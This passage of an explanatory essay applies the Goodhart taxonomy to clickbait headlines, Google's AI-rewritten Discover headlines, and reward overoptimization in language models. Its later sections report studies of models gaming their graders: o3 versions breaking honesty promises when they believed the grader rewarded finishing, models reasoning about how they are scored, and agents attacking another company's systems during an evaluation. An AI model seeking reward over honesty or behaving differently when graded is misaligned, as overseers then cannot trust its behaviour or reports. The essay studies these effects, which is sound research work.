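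If text feedback does add harm, something other than a better understanding of the audience may be the cause. Text feedback also produced larger average gains in all three tasks, so the extra harm could come from stronger optimization for the same goal. The text feedback models also trained on thousands of additional comments written by GPT-4o-mini and may have picked up its style. Researchers could test this by training another model on the same comments attached to the wrong messages, so that it learned the style but not the reasons.

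El and Zou also had no control for the effect of selection. They compared each trained model with its untrained version, so the changes include any effect of training a model on its own writing. If a model trained on randomly chosen messages invented as many numbers, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

### AI-written headlines in Google Discover

Google now uses AI-written headlines in Discover, its feed of news and other articles for smartphone users. Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) covered the first examples in December 2025, when Google called them a "small UI experiment". By January, Google was calling them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", as Hollister (2026) reports in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. The headlines appear on stories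 about trending topics, and many misrepresent the articles, according to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026).

The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* gives an example from the technology site Ars Technica, which warned in its headline that Valve's Steam Machine resembles a games console but would probably not be priced like one. Google's AI changed the headline to "Steam Machine price revealed", which was false. In its rules for Discover, Google tells publishers not to use clickbait.

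Such headlines don't show that Google trained the model on clicks, because a program that only shortens headlines could also turn a warning about a price into an announcement of a price. "User satisfaction" might refer to clicks, survey answers or something else.

However the model is trained, its rewrites change how readers select among publishers. A click on a rewritten headline is weak evidence of how well the publisher's own headline would have done, and *Does this headline even matter?* points out that readers may blame the publisher for a misleading rewrite. A careful outlet could therefore lose trust because of wording it never approved. A model that rewrites headlines for many outlets can also give them all the same style at once, which took years when writers copied one another.

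Google has since tested rewritten headlines in Search, according to OECD's *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2026). Shelby Blackley, who manages search traffic for the sports site The Athletic, says in CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) that it feels almost as if publishers are losing all control. Tobitt reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (June 2026) that Google had begun replacing some publishers' links in Discover with AI-written posts that summarize several related stories. Readers who see only such a post cannot choose between the publishers' headlines.

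## Which Goodhart effect each case shows

A teasing headline can benefit the outlet that publishes it while wasting the reader's time. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect relative to a goal that the optimizer intends, but a market has no intentions. To say which effect a case shows, we therefore first have to name the principal, the person or organisation whose goal the clicks stand for.

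### Whose goal the clicks stand for

One tweet announced a Real Madrid player's positive coronavirus test without naming the player. Suppose it drew twice as many clicks as it would have with the name.

| Principal | Proxy | Goal | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher that lives on advertising | Clicks | Page views | Nothing |
| Publisher that lives on subscriptions | Clicks | Readers who stay | Some of those who clicked felt cheated |
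| Facebook or Twitter | Clicks | Posts that interest users | The outlet raised clicks without raising interest |
| Reader | How promising the headline looks | An article worth the time | The article held one name |

Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar distinction in a footnote to their example of a teacher who alters test scores. They treat the example as a causal effect, assuming that the teacher herself uses the scores to promote learning. If a school uses the scores to manage the teacher, she is an agent with her own goals, and the case is different.

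A drift that nobody intended can still involve a Goodhart effect, which requires only that someone has a goal and selects on a proxy for it. A reader who opens whatever sounds intriguing is doing this. If market selection alone has multiplied the outlets with teasing headlines, her rule now brings her worse articles, although no writer set out to mislead her. In Alchian's illustration, the crowd on the one good road results from selection without any Goodhart effect, because no one takes a traveller's progress as a sign of anything else.

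The principal's exact goal also matters. In the simulation of competing laboratories, a laboratory with an effort of 75 publishes about 5 true findings per 100 steps, and one with an effort of 1 publishes about 8. A funder who wanted as many true findings as possible, and could sort out the false ones at no cost, would have no reason to object to rewarding publications. A funder who wants to rely on what she reads would object, because the share of findings that are false rises from 36 to 88 percent as effort falls from 75 to 1. Publications were a bad measure for her from the start, because laboratories differed only in effort and those that published more also published less reliable findings.

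### Luck and range

The winners of headline tests show the regressional effect most clearly. The editor is the principal, the true click rate is the goal and the measured click rate is the proxy. When publishers repeated their tests, the winner often changed, as one would expect if luck had decided many of the first results. The newspaper that told its staff to look for another dancing police officer every year had the same problem. It had picked its most successful video from a great many, so the next one was likely to do worse even if it was just as good.

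Two cases may show the extremal effect. In both, the proxy is a rule about wording and the goal is clicks or likes. Among Upworthy's more concrete headlines, the vaguer ones drew more clicks, but among the vaguest headlines the relationship reversed. An editor who learned the rule from ordinary headlines and kept applying it would eventually lose clicks. At the German newspapers, likes and shares rose with clickbait only up to a point. In both cases, most headlines stayed short of the point where the rule fails, so the reversal did little damage.

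Critics of clickbait usually have another extremal effect in mind, in which value to the reader falls as clicks rise. The closest evidence comes from Facebook's surveys, in which users mostly said they preferred informative headlines, although teasing posts drew many clicks. Clicks and stated preferences therefore disagreed about teasing posts, but the extremal effect also requires that they had agreed about plainer ones, which the surveys don't establish. The forty million headlines that Nickl and colleagues collected can't be used to test this, because they come without clicks or any measure of value.

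### When an editor inserts the winning phrase

Suppose half of a newspaper's stories are strong, and its writers put "here's why" in the headlines of 60 percent of the strong stories and 20 percent of the weak ones. An editor who fills the front page with existing headlines that contain the phrase will get strong stories three times out of four. If she instead orders writers to put the phrase in every headline, only half of the headlines with it will lead to strong stories, and readers can no longer use it to tell strong stories from weak ones.

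Only the second editor causes this damage, by intervening rather than selecting as the first does. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal Goodhart effect does not require uncertainty or misunderstanding. In their example, someone with a good model of wind speeds builds so many windmills in one area that they slow the wind. The second editor may likewise know all the percentages and still destroy the signal by acting on it.

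An A/B test would measure how a phrase in the headline affects clicks. But the article is the same under both headlines, so a rise in clicks does not measure what readers get from it.

Training can insert a phrase on a larger scale. Fine-tuning on Upworthy's test results led one model to use "shocking" for stories where nobody had tested the word. This looks like a causal Goodhart effect, although word counts don't measure how readers would have responded.

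An editor can also intervene on a shared cause of clicks and value, such as a story's subject. Elizabeth did this when she assigned crime stories that she expected to draw clicks. Readers may be no worse off, but once all the stories are about popular subjects, subject no longer explains why some draw more clicks than others, and the remaining differences in clicks may be a weaker guide to which stories matter. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, and the scores on two tests then become less closely related.

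### Writers and outlets with goals of their own

The clearest adversarial case in the newsroom studies comes from a manager of headline tests, who had heard from reporters that they wrote very clickbaity headlines to win the tests and get more views. The newsroom used the tests to find the headline that suited its readers best, but the reporters knew the rule and wanted exposure. This is a cobra effect, because the newsroom created the motive by giving winners more views. Campbell's law better fits the outlets that posted teasing headlines on Facebook, because their advertising income already gave them a motive.

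An adversarial agent needs some mechanism to break the link between proxy and goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that it can create an extremal effect, worsen a regressional one or intervene causally. The same headline can therefore be extremal in its mechanism and adversarial in its origin. Suppose a reporter leaves out a player's name to win a test, and this pushes the click rate into a range where clicks are no longer a sign of a good article. A colleague who has always written that way, and who kept her job because such headlines did well, could write the same headline without thinking about the test.

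The headline would not show which reporter wrote it, but their later work might. If the newsroom stopped giving winners more views, the first reporter should soon go back to naming players, while the second should carry on unchanged. A writer who picked up the habit from click counts falls between the two, because clicks shaped what she does but she has no plan for beating the test. Calling her an adversary would add nothing to the description of how she learned.

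An agent can plan without understanding readers. The teenagers in Veles chose their subjects by watching which stories did well on Facebook. They were pursuing money at the expense of the purpose of Facebook's ranking, whether or not they knew why Trump stories did best.

### Objections to the four labels

The adversarial label therefore classifies cases on a different basis from the other three. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post about Garrabrant's first version of the scheme, objects that the regressional and extremal effects have statistical definitions while the adversarial one refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post also finds "adversarial" very broad. A badly designed bonus and an executive who falsifies the company's earnings would both fall under it.

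Manheim replied in the comments that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He also acknowledged that the adversarial effect was less clear than the others and needed more work. His reply fits the two reporters well. A good description of a case gives both how the link between clicks and value broke and why someone broke it, since these are separate facts. A case can belong under more than one of the four headings, so a count should not treat them as mutually exclusive.

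The post also argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law, using height as a proxy for basketball skill as an example. The best player may be 6 feet 3 inches tall, so choosing by height alone would miss him. But if average skill keeps rising with height across the whole range, height is as good a measure after selection as it was before. The post suggests reserving the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect measure.

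Whether a measure gets worse in this situation depends on which statistic one calculates. Suppose noise accounts for half the variance in headlines' measured click rates. The correlation between measured and true rates is then 0.71 across all headlines but only 0.38 among the top tenth by measured rate, because their measured rates lie close together while the uncertainty about each true rate is as large as before. Yet the editor can use the measure in the same way for both groups, since the best guess is still that half of any headline's lead over the overall average will last.

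The objection is therefore fair for Upworthy's tests, since choosing the winner was still the right decision. But the fall in correlation is enough to meet Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

### When noise alone makes selection harmful

The basketball argument assumes that a higher score indicates a better option, however high the score gets. This can fail even if the noise is unrelated to quality. Suppose half of a publisher's writers are good and score 1, and half are weak and score 0. One in a hundred writers in each group also has a viral hit, which adds 10 points.

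| Writers the publisher keeps | Share of them who are good |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 99% |
| Top 10% | 95% |
| Top 1% | 50% |

The top 1 percent are simply the writers who had a hit, so they are no better than a random group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when this happens. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy,

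M = G + ξ,

and follow the goal as the principal keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction by M. What matters is the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. With a bell curve for both G and ξ, the goal keeps improving. With a bounded goal and an exponential tail, which is heavier, it improves up to a point and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. Their strong version, in which the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options, appears when a bounded goal meets a power law, which has a heavier tail still. The goal first rises and then falls back toward the average.

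This happens because, under a power law, noise that exceeds a threshold x exceeds it on average by an amount proportional to x. A poor option needs more noise than a good one to pass the score cutoff, so the poor options that pass tend to score higher than the good ones that do.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with such noise. If measure and goal have a correlation of ρ over all options, the fraction kept should be at least about √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping roughly the top half, while keeping only the top 1 percent would require 0.99995. The limit does not apply to Upworthy's tests, because the luck in click counts roughly follows a bell curve. It may apply to page views, since reporters told Ben-Menachem that a link on Reddit or Google's front page could matter more than the reporting. If such windfalls follow a power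 law, a publisher who promotes the few writers with the most page views may choose worse than one who dismisses the few with the fewest. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured the tail for writers' traffic.

Noise that is independent of the goal can cancel the benefit of selection, but it can't make the selected group worse than average. A better option needs less luck to score above any given threshold, so it is always at least as likely to do so as a worse one. The selected group can be worse than average only if the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal depends on the goal.

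Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such dependence. If both quantities follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal still rises without limit as the principal selects harder, even though its correlation with the measure goes to zero. They call this benign. In their heavy-tailed example, very large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is close to zero, its lowest possible value. Among options whose measure exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is then about

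(η/m)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 10 leaves an average goal of about 0.01, compared with 1 for all options. With b = 4 it leaves 0.001. The lighter tail does more harm here because an extreme discrepancy then requires a goal even closer to zero. In the news business, the equivalent would be a world in which only worthless stories could go viral on a huge scale.

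Readers who change in response to what they see may also create heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. The test used to pick the system's settings greatly underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the setting with the best test score gave a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as only suggestive because they chose the user's behaviour themselves.

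### Reading the overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues applied Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme to their own experiment, in which the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise that is either normal or confined to a small range, the expected gold reward rises whenever the proxy does, only more slowly, so such noise cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of another kind, which would include the heavy tails just described, or another Goodhart effect was involved.

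They consider the second more likely and divide the damage between the two constants in their formula. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward initially rises with slope α, and they interpret the difference between the two slopes as the regressional effect. They attribute most of the β term, which bends the gold reward's curve down, to the extremal effect. The next table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values, where the proxy gains 1 point per unit of d, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1.

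| d | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Lost to the regressional effect | Lost to the extremal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

On this reading, the two losses need different remedies. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements during RL reduces the β loss but not the α loss. Larger reward models had smaller β values, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness to unfamiliar outputs.

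Gao and colleagues illustrate the extremal and causal effects with answer length. In the extremal case, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers so long that the rule no longer holds. The effect is causal if length goes with quality only because informative answers happen to be long, since padding an answer then does not improve it at any length. Blendle's editors may have made the causal mistake when they doubled the length of headlines without any detectable effect on clicks. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look like regressional ones in their data, so their curves cannot separate the two.

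In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. did not expect any adversarial effect, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of this.

### Models that represent their scorer

Training can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't represent the scorer. The one-parameter policy described earlier ended up teasing 99 percent of the time, though a single parameter can't encode a belief about the reward model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about the grader. Similarly, a headline writer may tease out of habit or because of a theory about which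 headlines win.

The two kinds of model may look identical in training, because doing what the developer wants usually earns the reward as well. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

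| Saved version | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than they had before the extra training, probably because all the documents made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. The o3 results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and they do not show how the released model behaves, because the saved versions had no safety training.

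If this is an adversarial effect, it is closest to the cobra effect, because the developer's own training tied the model's behaviour to the grader. The test does not establish what goal the model has, because a model would follow the grader whether it sought approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective.

Models' written comments about their scorers are harder to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about how someone scores or oversees a task, rather than about the task itself. The version on OpenAI's site reports that metagaming became more common during part of the capabilities training of o3 and later models. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions their reading of the transcripts and quotes their statement that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm".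 *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but treats that rate as a lower bound because a model can be aware of a test without writing so.

Evidence from inside the models reduces this uncertainty somewhat. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the task nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand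 how the scorer worked.

This evidence doesn't show that a model trained on clicks represents its reward model. Jiang and colleagues report that AdLlama's texts became irrelevant or repetitive when they trained it too long, but an extremal effect can explain that. El and Zou's text feedback method comes closer to showing this, since it trained models to predict what the audience would think. In their main experiment, though, it caused little more harm than imitating the winners had.

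### The cases side by side

| Case | Principal and goal | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy's test winners | Editor: true click rate | Regressional | In another archive, winners often changed when publishers repeated a test |
| A rule to tease more | Editor: clicks or likes | Extremal | The rule reverses at the extreme, but most headlines stayed short of it |
| A winning phrase in every headline | Editor: value to the reader | Causal | Plausible, but nobody has measured value before and after |
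| Reporters who tease to win tests | Editor: the headline that suits readers | Adversarial | One interviewee's account |
| Outlets posting on Facebook | Facebook: posts that interest users | Adversarial, by way of the others | Clickbait fell after the 2016 announcement, possibly for other reasons |
| Drift in forty million headlines | Reader: a worthwhile article | Unknown | The data include neither clicks nor value |
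| Simulated laboratories | Funder: reliable findings | None, since the proxy was poor from the start | Reliability falls as publications rise, at every level of effort |
| AdLlama after too much training | Developer: effective ads | Extremal | The score rose while the texts became irrelevant |
| Headline model that overuses "shocking" | Developer: engaging headlines | Causal | The word spread to stories on which nobody had tested it |
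| Models trained on a simulated audience | Developer: persuasive, truthful messages | Unclear | Invented figures rose in most cases, and no control isolates the audience's influence |
| Late version of o3 | Developer: honesty | Adversarial | Behaviour followed beliefs about the grader |

The Goodhart labels are least certain where the goal is value to the reader, because none of the headline studies measured that value after people had read the article.

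### Telling the effects apart

Repeating a measurement tests for noise. In the earlier example, a headline that measured 2.9 percent should settle near 2.45. If a second test gives about 2.45, luck inflated the first result. If it gives 2.9 again, and readers still say the article wasted their time, the high click rate is real but doesn't reflect the article's value to readers. A retest can therefore distinguish heavy-tailed noise from an extremal effect, although both make the chosen headlines disappointing. A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so a developer has to rescore the text with a second reward model trained on different comparisons.

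Testing for an extremal effect requires measuring the goal both inside and beyond the usual range. A publisher could write headlines for one article that run from plain to extremely teasing, show each to a random group, and ask the people who clicked whether the article was worth their time. If their ratings rise with the click rate at first and then fall, the effect is extremal. If the ratings fall from the start, clicks were always a poor proxy. Only people who clicked would give ratings, and teasing headlines attract different people from plain ones, so the publisher should also ask some readers who received the article without choosing it.

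Changing or removing the metric shows whether anyone is working toward it. A market of writers with fixed styles responds only as some of them gain or lose readers, and a policy that does not represent its scorer responds only after new training. An agent that knows the metric can respond at once. At Gawker.com, writers turned to more substantial stories on the days when a colleague was responsible for traffic. German newspapers may have shown similar foresight when they cut back on clickbait after Facebook's 2016 announcement. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may behave badly when its grader is absent, flawed or no longer able to influence it. Without a grader, seeking approval no longer ties the model's behaviour to what its developers want.

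A quick response still doesn't prove an adversarial effect, since a loyal employee would also change her headlines on hearing that the rules had changed. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that EU law required it, because it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law. They later made the grader's preferences conflict with another party's for this reason. A newsroom could do the same by paying a bonus for clicks while the editor asks for plain headlines, then switching to a bonus for plain headlines while the editor asks for teasing ones. Reporters who followed the bonus both times would be pursuing the metric rather than trying to please the editor.
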